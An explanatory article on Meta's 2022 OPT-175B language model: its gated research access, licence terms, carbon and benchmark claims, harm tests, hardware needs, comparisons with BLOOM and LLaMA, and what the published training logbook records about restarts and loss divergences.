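# Meta's OPT-175B: gated research access and a published training logbook

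## What Meta released in May 2022 and the reasons it gave

OPT, short for Open Pre-trained Transformers, is a family of nine language models that Meta began to release on 3 May 2022. The largest, OPT-175B, has 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Meta set out to match. Anyone could download the smaller models, but only researchers whom Meta approved could get OPT-175B. Meta also published its code and the log its engineers had kept during training.

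A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that start out random. During training, software runs a vast amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The trained model can continue any text, and it can answer questions because a likely continuation of a question is an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its internal workings and train it further.

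OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model. Users could give it a task without retraining it, either by describing the task in the prompt (zero-shot use) or by also including one or several worked examples (one-shot and few-shot use).

The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022) recounts that OpenAI saw a business in GPT-3 and sold access through an API. Customers could send text to the model and get replies, but they could not obtain its weights. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) therefore classes GPT-3 as "limited access", between open and closed models. Few outsiders could afford to train a substitute. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper that accompanied Meta's release,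 reports using 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips for OPT-175B. Outsiders could download other models, but the largest from EleutherAI, a nonprofit group, had 20 billion parameters, and Meta's own earlier dense models stopped at 13 billion.

### The items and their terms

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Eight models with 125 million, 350 million, 1.3, 2.7, 6.7, 13, 30 and 66 billion parameters | Open weights under a noncommercial licence; the 66-billion model followed on 23 May |
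| OPT-175B | Gated access: weights on request, under a noncommercial licence |
| metaseq, the code for training and running the models | Public repository |
| Logbook of the OPT-175B training run | Public, in the same repository |
| Datasheet (a standard questionnaire about the training data) and model card (a statement of the model's uses and limits) | Public, as appendices to the paper |
| Training data | Description only |

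The training corpus combined existing public collections of books, news, web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit threads, about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. Meta answered "Not at this time" to the datasheet's question about whether third parties would get the dataset. An outsider could download the public collections, but that would not reproduce the corpus, because Zhang and colleagues had removed near-duplicates, dropped parts of one collection that seemed to make training unstable, and kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by about two thirds.

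*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project that tested 30 models under the same conditions, found that OPT-175B reproduced long passages of the children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* A researcher with the weights can study how the model does this, but cannot look up how often the passages occurred in the training data.

### Meta's case for sharing

The reasons are spread over the paper and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), the announcement of 3 May. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

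1. Only a few rich laboratories have full access to large language models. Everyone else has an API at best.
2. Without full access, researchers cannot work out how and why the models behave as they do, and this holds back work on bias, toxicity and robustness.
3. The research community as a whole should define risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and it can do so only if it has models to study.
4. Training such a model costs a great deal of money and carbon, so sharing one is better than having every group train its own.
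5. Therefore a developer with such a model should give it to researchers, though not yet to commercial users.

Premise 1 was true in early 2022. Premise 2 is partly true, and the paper contains evidence on both sides. Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-3's stereotypes and toxicity through OpenAI's API, so a good deal of bias research was evidently possible without the weights. But when OPT-175B did better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, they could only speculate about the cause. One guess was that the API added safety controls to the original model. Researchers who have only an API do not know exactly what system they are testing, which makes it much harder to explain or repair a fault and somewhat harder to detect one.

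Premise 3 is the weakest. People can say what counts as harmful text without holding a model's weights, and gated access reaches only the applicants a company approves, not the whole community. The hardware requirement also limited who could run the model. Meta AI advertised that OPT-175B would run on "only 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs", which was modest for the field but still more than many university groups could be expected to have free.

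The saving in premise 4 is real only if other groups don't train their own models. The BigScience workshop, a research collaboration, was already working on one, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training the model used 433 megawatt-hours, more than training OPT-175B did. BLOOM is multilingual and OPT is mostly English, so BLOOM didn't simply duplicate OPT, but groups will often have a reason like this to want their own model.

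Much of the announcement's persuasive force comes from two phrases. "Democratizing", in the title, strictly describes wider access, but it also suggests a share in decisions. This helps connect premise 2 to premise 3, because people who receive the model become "voices" in setting the ethics of the technology. "Open science" presents publication as normal practice, in line with a standing commitment and with earlier Meta projects such as the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Neither phrase fits the restricted access to OPT-175B very well. Meta AI justified the noncommercial licence separately, as a way to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The Decoder pointed to motives that the announcement left out, namely that Meta wanted language models for moderation and voice assistants, and that the release would raise its standing with young AI scientists, who were scarce.

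### The guidance Meta cited

Meta said the release followed two sets of published guidance. One was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a body that brings together companies, academics and civil society. Its two recommendations for individual researchers are to report three things in their papers (the contribution and its motivation, the possible downstream consequences, and the computing power used) and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.

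Meta did more than this on computing power, publishing the number of chips, their speed and a day-by-day log. It also stated its motivation clearly. It said less about consequences. Zhang and colleagues are frank about the model's faults, including toxic output, stereotypes and false statements, and they cite other work on the risks of language models. The Partnership on AI, however, advises authors to concentrate on the marginal capability that their own contribution adds. A replication of GPT-3 adds little capability, so on that reading a citation might be enough. But OPT also gave people possession of the weights, and the paper does not analyze what an ill-intentioned holder could do with them that an API customer could not. The two recommendations support Meta's documentation, but they do not call for the release of weights, code or logs, and they are neutral on its decision to share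 the model.

The other text is guidance on bias in AI that NIST, the US standards agency, published in March 2022. Section 3.4 covers governance inside organisations that build or deploy AI systems. NIST recommends monitoring systems after deployment, giving users ways to report errors and seek redress, putting policies in writing, standardising documentation, and making a named person or team accountable for bias. It also recommends that experts with the authority to change a design question it, a practice called "effective challenge", and that teams share information about incidents.

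The release met the documentation part, though carelessly in places. Meta answered in one section of the datasheet that some documents relate to people, but answered "No" when the next section asked the same question, and so skipped the questions about consent. The model card gives email addresses for questions, and the list of contributions names two people for "responsible AI conduct", which provides some accountability. Neither the paper nor the announcement describes monitoring, a redress procedure or an effective challenge to the design. Monitoring in NIST's sense would have been close to impossible for the smaller models, because a developer cannot watch what people do with weights on their own machines. Section 3.4 was an odd authority to cite for releasing a model, because it addresses organisations that keep control of their systems.

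### One seventh of the carbon

Zhang and colleagues put the emissions of OPT-175B at 75 tons of CO2 equivalent, against an estimated 500 tons for GPT-3. They therefore claim in their abstract that OPT-175B required "only 1/7th the carbon footprint to develop". "Develop" is the wrong verb, because the 75 tons exclude trial runs, the smaller baseline models and downtime. In a footnote, they say that including these makes the total roughly twice as high, or about 150 tons. That is plausible, since *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites evidence that such extra runs can account for at least half of a model's footprint. Comparing 150 tons with 500 would be unfair because the GPT-3 estimate covers training alone, so Meta's claim, if it holds, applies only to the final runs.

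Engineering explains only part of the gap in emissions between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. According to *BLOOM*, GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, about four times the 324 that OPT-175B took. The rest of the gap comes from the carbon intensity of the electricity. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) lists 429 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour for GPT-3 and 231 for OPT. The GPT-3 figure is a US average that the original estimate assumed. Meta credited the saving to its software and to newer Nvidia chips, and did not mention the grid.

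*LLaMA* (2023), a later Meta paper, allows a cleaner comparison, because its calculation ignores where the data centre stood:

992 chips × 34 days × 24 hours × 400 watts × 1.1 ≈ 356 megawatt-hours

The factor of 1.1 covers the data centre's overhead, such as cooling. At a US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 137 tons. GPT-3's 1,287 megawatt-hours would come to about 495 tons on the same electricity. So without any difference in electricity source, the work of Meta's engineers and the chips they used would bring emissions down to a little over a quarter of GPT-3's.

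### Parity with GPT-3

The abstract also describes OPT-175B as "comparable to GPT-3". To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran their models on 16 standard tasks, mostly common-sense reasoning, science questions and reading comprehension. They used OpenAI's prompts and compared the results mainly with the scores OpenAI published in 2020.

In zero-shot tests, Meta's researchers report that OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on 3. They name only two of those three, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MultiRC (reading comprehension), and their counts add up to 16 only if the correct number is two. On three other tasks, both model families gave erratic results, probably because the tests are so small; one has 56 questions. OPT always did better on the remaining task, but the researchers doubted OpenAI's published figure. They also couldn't reproduce OpenAI's MultiRC score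 when they ran GPT-3 through the API, so some of the difference on that task may come from the testing procedure.

OPT compares less favourably with GPT-3 when the prompt includes worked examples. Zhang and colleagues call the one-shot and few-shot averages similar in the body of the paper, but their caption to the graph of those averages concedes that OPT "lags behind". The shortfall matters for a replication because OpenAI had titled its GPT-3 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners".

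*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, an independent study that counts OPT-175B as open despite the gate, found that it was generally the most accurate open model. The best open model on a task usually came within five points of the best non-open model, except in retrieval and on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. OPT-175B scored 29.4% on reasoning problems in plain language, ahead of the original GPT-3. Human raters found its made-up headlines more like real news than GPT-3's, by 4.31 to 4.11 on a five-point scale.

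All such comparisons with another laboratory's scores are somewhat unreliable, because scores can depend heavily on how the test is presented. In the same project, OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, when each ending came in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when the endings came together as in a multiple-choice exam.

By 2022, OpenAI was also offering text-davinci-002, a newer model further trained to follow instructions. It scored 65.1% on those reasoning problems and won more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on accuracy. OPT-175B had no such training. Zhang and colleagues admit that when it was given a direct instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out.

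That may be part of why people who used the models rated OPT well below what its benchmark scores suggested. Ben Cottier, who studied how GPT-3-like models spread to other developers, had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. After readers objected that practitioners found it much worse in use, he replied that he probably would not do so if he were starting the project again, and that he had missed evidence while his report sat unpublished for some months. The complaints were impressions rather than measurements, and some of the people making them may have been comparing OPT with the newer OpenAI model. They do not overturn the benchmark results for the 2020 GPT-3, but they are a reason to read "comparable" as a statement about test scores.

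## How researchers got access to OPT-175B, and what the restrictions could prevent

Meta restricted access to OPT-175B because Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before companies built products on it, and because Meta AI wanted to prevent misuse. The paper offers a good deal of evidence for the concern about limitations, since the model did badly on several tests of harmful output, but much less for the concern about misuse.

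### The harm tests

The largest test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 of them at random and had OPT-175B write 25 continuations of each, every one 20 tokens long. They averaged the estimated probability that a continuation was toxic, grouping the results by how toxic the opening was. OPT-175B had a higher toxicity rate than either Davinci, the GPT-3 model on OpenAI's API, or Google's PaLM. All three models' continuations became more toxic as the openings did. The researchers suspected that unmoderated social media text in the training data caused OPT-175B's higher rate, but they did not train a model without it to check. When discussing hate speech, they also guessed that OpenAI's API had added safety controls. If it had, those controls would account for some of the gap with Davinci but not for the gap with PaLM.

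CrowS-Pairs tests for stereotyping with pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype about a group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so higher is worse. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. OPT-175B did worse in seven of the nine categories, tied on disability and did better on religion. On StereoSet, a similar test, OPT-175B did slightly better, with a stereotype score of 59.9 against 60.8 for GPT-3 (Davinci). The gaps are small and in opposite directions, so they are poor evidence that either model is more prejudiced than the other. But the scores suggest that both models clearly prefer stereotypes, since a model with no preference would score about 50.

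Two more tests dealt with conversation. One checked whether a model recovers, for instance by apologising, after someone objects to an offensive remark. OPT-175B did about as well as an older model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on Reddit. The other scored how unsafe the replies were at four levels of sensitivity, with lower scores being safer. At the "Unsafe" level, OPT-175B scored 0.567, the Reddit model scored 0.450, and two chatbots that Meta had trained further on curated conversations scored 0.250 and 0.289. On harmless topics, OPT-175B scored 0.033 against the Reddit model's 0.300. Meta oddly described this as marginally better.

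Zhang and colleagues concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". They found that OPT-175B could produce toxic text even from fairly innocuous prompts, and that prompts designed to provoke it were "trivial to find". They still applied no mitigations, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. That was reasonable for a replication, and people who study toxicity need an unfiltered model, but it left the restrictions on access and use as the only safeguards.

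These tests measure what the model tends to write, not what a fraudster or propagandist could do with it. The paper also reports harm results only for OPT-175B, not for the smaller models, which anyone could download.

### From application to download

Academic researchers and people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories could apply for access. *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model was not available to military researchers or to people who work with biometric or surveillance data. The licence is narrower. It bans certain uses, so an army researcher could in principle have applied with a non-military project.

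Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), an update of 26 July, describes the rest of the procedure. Applicants filled in a request form. Meta gave high priority to those who:

1. linked to their earlier publications;
2. had an email address from an academic institution or an industry research lab;
3. described their intended research in detail.

Staff then checked by hand that the information was consistent and accurate, and successful applicants received a link to download the model.

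These criteria are a sensible way to check whether an applicant is a researcher, and they would have stopped most anonymous applicants. But Meta AI does not describe assessing whether a proposed project was itself risky, and the criteria fit the eligibility rules badly. Someone at a ministry or a charity was eligible but would normally lack the right kind of email address, and a doctoral student might have no publications to link to.

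By the date of the update, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 "individuals and institutions" had requested access. Meta had granted it to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs. The number granted access was at most about 15% of the number that had requested it.

Meta did not necessarily reject the other 85%. It was admitting people gradually and gave no figure for refusals, so many applicants may have been waiting. The two counts may also use different units. If five people at one university applied separately and Meta recorded the university as one approved entity, five requests would show up as one approval. Anyone planning a similar release can draw a firmer lesson from the volume of requests. Meta received more than 50 a day, and its procedure relied on manual checks.

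The projects Meta AI listed included protein design, quantum physics, compression algorithms and translation for languages with little data. Few of them studied the model's own faults, although such research had been the main argument for sharing it. The list is only a selection, though, so the proportions among all 668 projects may have been different.

### The licence

ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License 2022* reproduces the agreement, which covered the smaller OPT models as well. It allows noncommercial research and forbids:

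- commercial or production use;
- military purposes and work "in the service of nuclear technology";
- surveillance, including research on surveillance;
- biometric processing;
- any use that breaks the law or infringes other people's rights, including access from a country under US embargo.

The bans also apply to data the model produces. A breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta can end it at any time by giving notice.

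The licence's omissions are at least as important as its restrictions. Holders did not have to store the weights securely, report on their work, submit to an audit or delete their copy when the licence ended. They could distribute copies for their own noncommercial research if they included the licence and a copyright notice. The same clause makes the licence personal and non-transferable, so the scope of this permission is open to dispute. Still, it is strange that Meta screened thousands of applicants but did not plainly forbid the successful ones from passing the model on. The most likely explanation is that Meta wrote one licence for the whole OPT family, since the permission makes sense for the models that anyone could download.

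### The hardware an approved applicant needed

Each parameter of OPT-175B takes up two bytes, so the weights alone fill

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 gigabytes

and the graphics chips that run the model must hold all of this in memory between them. Nvidia sold the V100 with either 16 or 32 gigabytes. Meta's setup of 16 chips must have used the larger version, which gives 512 gigabytes and leaves room for the text being processed. Alpa's *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation*, a page from a project that makes software for running large models, calculates that 22 of the smaller chips would be needed.

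Besides chips, setting up OPT-175B required a lot of ordinary memory. According to Alpa's setup guide, the weights came in 992 pieces, and merging them took about 700 gigabytes. Training the model further took even more memory, because the method Meta used keeps two extra four-byte numbers for every parameter, which adds 1,400 gigabytes. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence as saying he would love to use OPT-175B but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model".

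The hardware requirement was bound to become a weaker barrier to misuse. In August 2022, Zeng, Liu, Du and colleagues published a version of *GLM-130B* (2022), a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, that stored each parameter in half a byte. It ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards with almost no loss of performance. The same compression would shrink OPT-175B to about 88 gigabytes, just under the 96 that four such cards hold, although some models lose more performance than others when compressed this way.

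People who only wanted to use the model did not need hardware or Meta's approval. Alpa ran a free website where visitors could type a prompt and read OPT-175B's continuation. Alpa invited amateurs to play with the model and warned them that "No safety measures are in place". In September, Synced's *Using State-Of-The-Art AI Models for Free* (2022) advertised a second free service, which was built with Colossal-AI software and required no registration. Visitors to these sites could not study or alter the weights, but they could generate as much toxic text as they wanted. It is debatable whether a public website counts as noncommercial research or as forbidden "production" use.

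### What Meta could do after the download

A company that offers a model through an API can monitor requests, add a filter and close a customer's account. Once an applicant had downloaded OPT-175B, Meta could do none of this. It could terminate the licence, but the downloaded copy would still work. To enforce the terms, Meta would have to learn of a breach and, if the holder still did not comply, sue in San Mateo County, California.

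Deterrence was the only protection left. A researcher who has given Meta a real name and a university address has a reputation to lose, which is a fairly good protection against open commercial use but does little once a stranger has a copy. By October 2023, an account called Neko-Institute-of-Science had posted *OPT-175B-NumPy*, a set of files labelled as the OPT-175B weights, on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The label does not prove that the files were genuine. If they were, anyone could get the weights without Meta's approval, and the licence's clause on distribution makes it uncertain whether the uploader even broke the licence.

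Someone who wanted a large model for a bad purpose could also get OPT-66B more easily, since it required no application. It was probably released on 23 June 2022, the date given in Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* and the first date in the commit log of Hugging Face's *opt-66b* (2022), although The Decoder gives 23 May. The download was about 125 gigabytes. Meta called it the largest open model then available without restrictions, although the noncommercial licence still applied.

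OPT-66B was trained on the same data as OPT-175B. If the Reddit text caused the toxicity, as Zhang and colleagues suspected, the smaller model would have the same fault, and restricting the larger one would do very little to reduce toxic text. The restrictions could withhold only the capabilities that OPT-66B lacked. Meta published no harm tests comparing the two models, so the paper gives no way to estimate that difference.

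### BLOOM, GLM-130B and LLaMA

Researchers also had an alternative of the same size within ten weeks. On 12 July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download after accepting the licence, as Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) explains. BLOOM was an imperfect substitute in English. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the GLM-130B team reported that its model beat BLOOM by 13% but OPT-175B by only 5.5%.

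| Model | Who could get the weights | Main limits on use | Revocable licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Applicants whom Meta approved | Noncommercial research; no military, surveillance or biometric use | Yes |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use allowed; specified harmful uses banned | No |
| GLM-130B, August 2022 | Users of a download link in the project's public repository, under its licence | Noncommercial research; no military use | Yes |
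| LLaMA, February 2023 | Applicants whom Meta approved | Noncommercial research | Yes |

BigScience had also considered a noncommercial licence. Its members explain, in an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that they found commercial use hard to define and "often less relevant to the risk of harms" than other features of an application. This is a good objection to Meta's terms, because a hospital's noncommercial experiment could hurt people, while a company that used the model to sort its own archive probably wouldn't hurt anyone.

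BigScience therefore banned particular uses, which BigDATAwire (2022) summarises as unlawful or otherwise harmful. Its licence (BigScience, 2022) lets holders redistribute BLOOM or run it as a service if they bind their own users to the same restrictions. BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could do so on a computer it did not control. Its terms had the same enforcement problem as Meta's, and BigScience, unlike Meta, had no list of known recipients.

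GLM-130B's terms were closer to Meta's. The *GLM-130B License*, as listed in ScanCode LicenseDB, limits the model to noncommercial research and bans military use. It also bans acts that may undermine China's "national security and national unity", and it sends disputes to a court in Beijing. Developers' use restrictions reflect their own politics and law, and a researcher who compares several models may have to comply with all of their licenses at once.

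Meta used the same procedure for LLaMA in February 2023. Researchers applied, Meta decided case by case, and the grant of rights in Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* is nearly word for word the one for OPT. Within days of the release, somebody leaked the weights through a public file-sharing link, and people Meta had never approved were soon running them. OPT-175B had no comparable public leak in its first weeks, although Meta had restricted access in much the same way. The most likely reason is that LLaMA was in greater demand, since far more people could use a leaked copy. Its largest model had 65 billion parameters and its smallest had 7 billion, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

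### Access since then

Even so, Meta continued to release model weights. In July 2023 it released those of Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), where he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their most capable models, but they give some vetted outsiders a different form of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR and three other organisations. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI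 can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Far fewer outsiders get this access than got OPT-175B, but the developer does not have to give each of them a permanent copy of the model.

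## What the training logbook records and how to read it

Meta put no restrictions on its records of how it trained OPT-175B. They are in the metaseq repository's chronicles folder, which contains the 114-page logbook, a separate logbook for the smaller models and some shorter progress updates. The last update gives the total computation.

Zhang and colleagues name ten people who trained and monitored OPT-175B. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a machine-learning forum, gives the number as nine and describes "months of around the clock work". The engineers on call kept the log as they went. According to a reader who replied to nharada on the forum Hacker News, they used no special software and added each entry at the top of one document. Anyone who wants to read the events in order therefore has to start at the end.

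Many entries are very short. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a chapter of course notes that uses OPT-175B as its main example, quotes "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." The first means that a node, one machine in the cluster, had failed and the job was going back in the queue. The label "12.52a" presumably identifies one attempt within run 12, the series of attempts that produced the final model. The second means that machine 68 needed replacing.

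Other entries explain decisions, such as why somebody lowered the learning rate at a certain step. The team also had software that charted the loss and other measurements, but a chart can show only that the rate dropped.

The published logbook is probably not quite what the engineers wrote, although Meta AI called it the "full logbook". It refers to the company that supplied the machines only as "CSP", for cloud service provider. Some tools have "cloud" in their names in this logbook but "azure" in the logbook for the smaller models, so the supplier was evidently Microsoft Azure, and somebody seems to have removed the name from the main logbook only. The edit is harmless, but a reader can't tell whether there were others.

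### Attempts before the final run

Meta's team had 1,024 chips for three months. According to the course notes, the engineers began with "kitchen-sink" runs, which tested the code, the model design and different mixtures of data on a smaller model. These runs exposed serious problems with the dataset. The engineers also found a bug in their tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within each layer of the model between several chips. The bug had already spoiled some of the runs they were using to choose settings.

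Small runs were an imperfect guide to full-scale training. A talk on OPT-175B at the @Scale engineering conference listed the "limitations of transferring results from small-scale experiments" among its topics, and according to the course notes, settings that suit a small model may not suit a large one. The team had no time to search for good settings at full size, so it mostly followed those that other laboratories had published. Its first full-scale run, run 11, still went so badly that the engineers abandoned it and started run 12.

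### Hardware failures

The run used 992 chips at a time, or 124 machines if each held the usual eight. All of them worked on the same training step together, so one fault could stop the whole job.

Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Each time, the engineers paused the run, used diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in about two months, nearly as many as the run used at any one time.

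The researchers estimated the paper's figure of 70 or more automatic restarts by comparing the number of machines replaced with the number of manual restarts, which assumes that each restart removed about one machine. The true number would be lower if the tests sometimes found several bad machines at once, and higher if the job sometimes crashed and resumed without a replacement. If the paper's figures are right, hardware interrupted the run roughly every 13 or 14 hours.

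The difference between 1,024 and 992 is 32 chips, or four spare machines, which is few for that failure rate. Getting more spares was also risky. Another reader in the Hacker News discussion quotes an entry in which the cloud company "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to replenish the spares.

The engineers also wrote that idle nodes cost $2,500 an hour. If that was the price of the whole cluster, it comes to about $2.44 per chip per hour, a believable rate for rented hardware. The expense explains why people watched the run at all hours.

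### Loss divergences

At each training step, the software measures the model's prediction error, or loss, on a batch of about two million tokens, then calculates a correction for every weight. Three settings are important for understanding what went wrong.

The learning rate determines how far each correction moves the weights. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the corrections overshoot and the loss can rise. Meta planned to increase the rate from zero to 0.00012 over the first 2,000 steps and then gradually reduce it to a tenth of that. The peak was rather high, since in the rest of the OPT family the rate stayed the same or fell as model size increased, down to 0.00008 for OPT-66B. The higher rate may have made OPT-175B less stable, but Meta did not test this.

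Gradient clipping limits the size of the corrections to the model's weights, so that one unusual batch of text cannot change the model too much. When their combined size exceeds a threshold, the software shrinks all the corrections in proportion until they meet it.

Loss scaling keeps very small corrections to the weights from becoming zero. Meta stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, which save memory but cannot represent very small values. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor before it calculates the corrections, then divides the corrections by the same factor. It reduces the factor whenever a result is too large to represent and raises it again after a period without such results. A factor that keeps falling means that the calculation is repeatedly producing values that are too large.

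Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the scaling factor tended to crash to zero and the final layer's outputs to grow sharply. So they restarted from a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the final layer's outputs would shrink instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate and continued training.

| Change during the run | Result that Meta reported |
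|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate | The run recovered |
| Reduce the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3, early in training | Training became more stable |
| Reset the loss-scaling factor | Some divergences ended, others did not |
| Replace the AdamW method with plain SGD | Progress soon stalled, and the team went back to AdamW |
| Install a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's training code | The final layer's outputs were under less pressure, and training ran faster |

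AdamW and SGD are methods for turning the calculated corrections into weight changes. AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every weight and uses them to adjust the size of that weight's change. Plain SGD keeps no such numbers and applies the same learning rate to every weight, and large language models usually learn poorly with it.

### Why 34 days of arithmetic took two months

Meta's final update gives the total computation as 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips reached 147 trillion FLOP per second each, a speed that Meta AI put at roughly 17% above what Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. At that speed, the run should have taken

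4.30 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds ≈ 34 days

The logbook covers 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said the training took 56 days. The extra week may be the abandoned run 11, which was part of the project but contributed nothing to the final model.

The cluster was working at least 61% of the time (34 days out of 56). This is a minimum because the paper gives the speed as "up to" 147 trillion FLOP per second, so 34 days is the shortest time in which the chips could have done the arithmetic. They were certainly slower for part of the run, because the new version of Megatron sped up training after it had begun. At an average of 120 trillion FLOP per second, the same work would take almost 42 days, which alone would explain about a third of the gap between 34 and 56 days.

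Restarts account for more of the lost time, because the machines stood idle and then had to repeat the work done between the last checkpoint and the failure. When the loss diverged, the engineers deliberately went back further, to a healthy checkpoint, which discarded more work.

The total of 4.30 × 10²³ almost certainly excludes this discarded work. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to calculate the corrections. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them, which adds another two. Meta's planned learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the model would have seen some of its 180-billion-token corpus more than once. Multiplying these figures gives

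8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10²³

and the parts of the calculation that this rule of thumb leaves out add about 3%, which brings the result to 4.3 × 10²³. The match is so close that Meta probably used a formula of this kind instead of measuring what the chips did. If so, the total describes one uninterrupted run. It includes the recalculated results, about a quarter of the whole, but leaves out repeated steps, run 11 and all the smaller experiments. Meta's LLaMA paper used the same 34 days when it estimated OPT-175B's energy consumption, so that estimate has the same omissions.

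Calendar time is the better basis for budgeting such a run. At $2,500 an hour, the cluster would cost about $2 million for 34 days and about $3.4 million for 56 days.

### What the record can and cannot prove

Zhang and colleagues published the log partly to show the "human overhead" of training at this scale, and it does that well. An ordinary technical paper would report the model's size and final settings, but not that ten people had to look after the run or that the hardware failed about twice a day. The log also covers choices that the paper passes over. For example, a Hacker News reader found in the logbook that the engineers had switched from one activation function (a simple operation that the network applies between layers) to another, while the paper mentions only the one they ended up using.

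The log is much weaker evidence about which changes helped. When the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, the lower rate may have prevented a second divergence, but restarting alone might have been enough. To find out, they would have had to restart from the same checkpoint with the old rate and compare the results. Since the run used nearly the whole cluster, each day of such a test would have cost about $60,000 and delayed the model by a day.

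Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test mid-run changes separately. They suggest that earlier papers left out details of such changes because their authors lacked the resources to test them this way. Zhang later said in a talk abstract, circulated in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, that experimentation at this scale can look "rather haphazard" because there is too little computing time to test every choice.

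Some logbook entries are better evidence than others. Training recovered several times after the engineers lowered the learning rate, which is some evidence that the remedy works. The trial of SGD is also informative because the engineers switched back afterwards, although a badly chosen learning rate can also make SGD stall. The upgrade to Megatron happened only once, amid other changes, so its effect on stability could easily be a coincidence. Other developers can reasonably use the log as a list of things to try and warning signs to watch for, but it would be a mistake to copy the final settings as though Meta had shown them to be the best.

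The changes also complicate the study of "the effect of scale alone", which Meta AI said the smaller models would make possible. OPT-175B differs from those models in more than size, because engineers altered its learning rate by hand as problems arose. Batch sizes also varied across the family, from half a million to four million tokens. If OPT-175B scores above or below the trend among the smaller models on some test, its unusual training is a possible cause.

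An outsider also cannot simply repeat the training run from the log. The paper calls the metaseq code "the final source of truth" for many details, but Meta created the public repository on 2 May 2022, four months after training ended, and the code kept changing. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes public software, dates the last update to April 2024 and lists the repository as archived, meaning it no longer accepts changes. The repository may not contain the version the engineers used on a given day in 2021.

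### BigScience's public logs

Meta AI hoped that OPT-175B would bring "an unprecedented level of transparency and openness" to the development of large language models. The word "unprecedented" is defensible for the release as a whole. According to Meta AI, no earlier language system of this size had come with both the trained model and the code to train it, and BLOOM was not ready until July. But the word overstates how new the logbook was, because BigScience was already publishing its training records.

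BigScience's repository, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes a short command for watching a training run's logs, updated hourly, from any computer. BigScience offered this first for a model with 13 billion parameters and then for one with 104 billion, which it trained to learn how to deal with instability. It also kept written chronicles of its main runs and a summary of the lessons.

BLOOM's training began on 11 March 2022, more than seven weeks before Meta's announcement, and BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) contains files uploaded that day. BigScience (2022) invited the public to follow the training through live charts and a Twitter account. The final run lasted 117 days, according to Weights & Biases' *BLOOM 176 Billion Parameter Multilingual Language Model Ready For Open Use*. Meta's researchers knew about the logs, since a footnote in their paper links to them.

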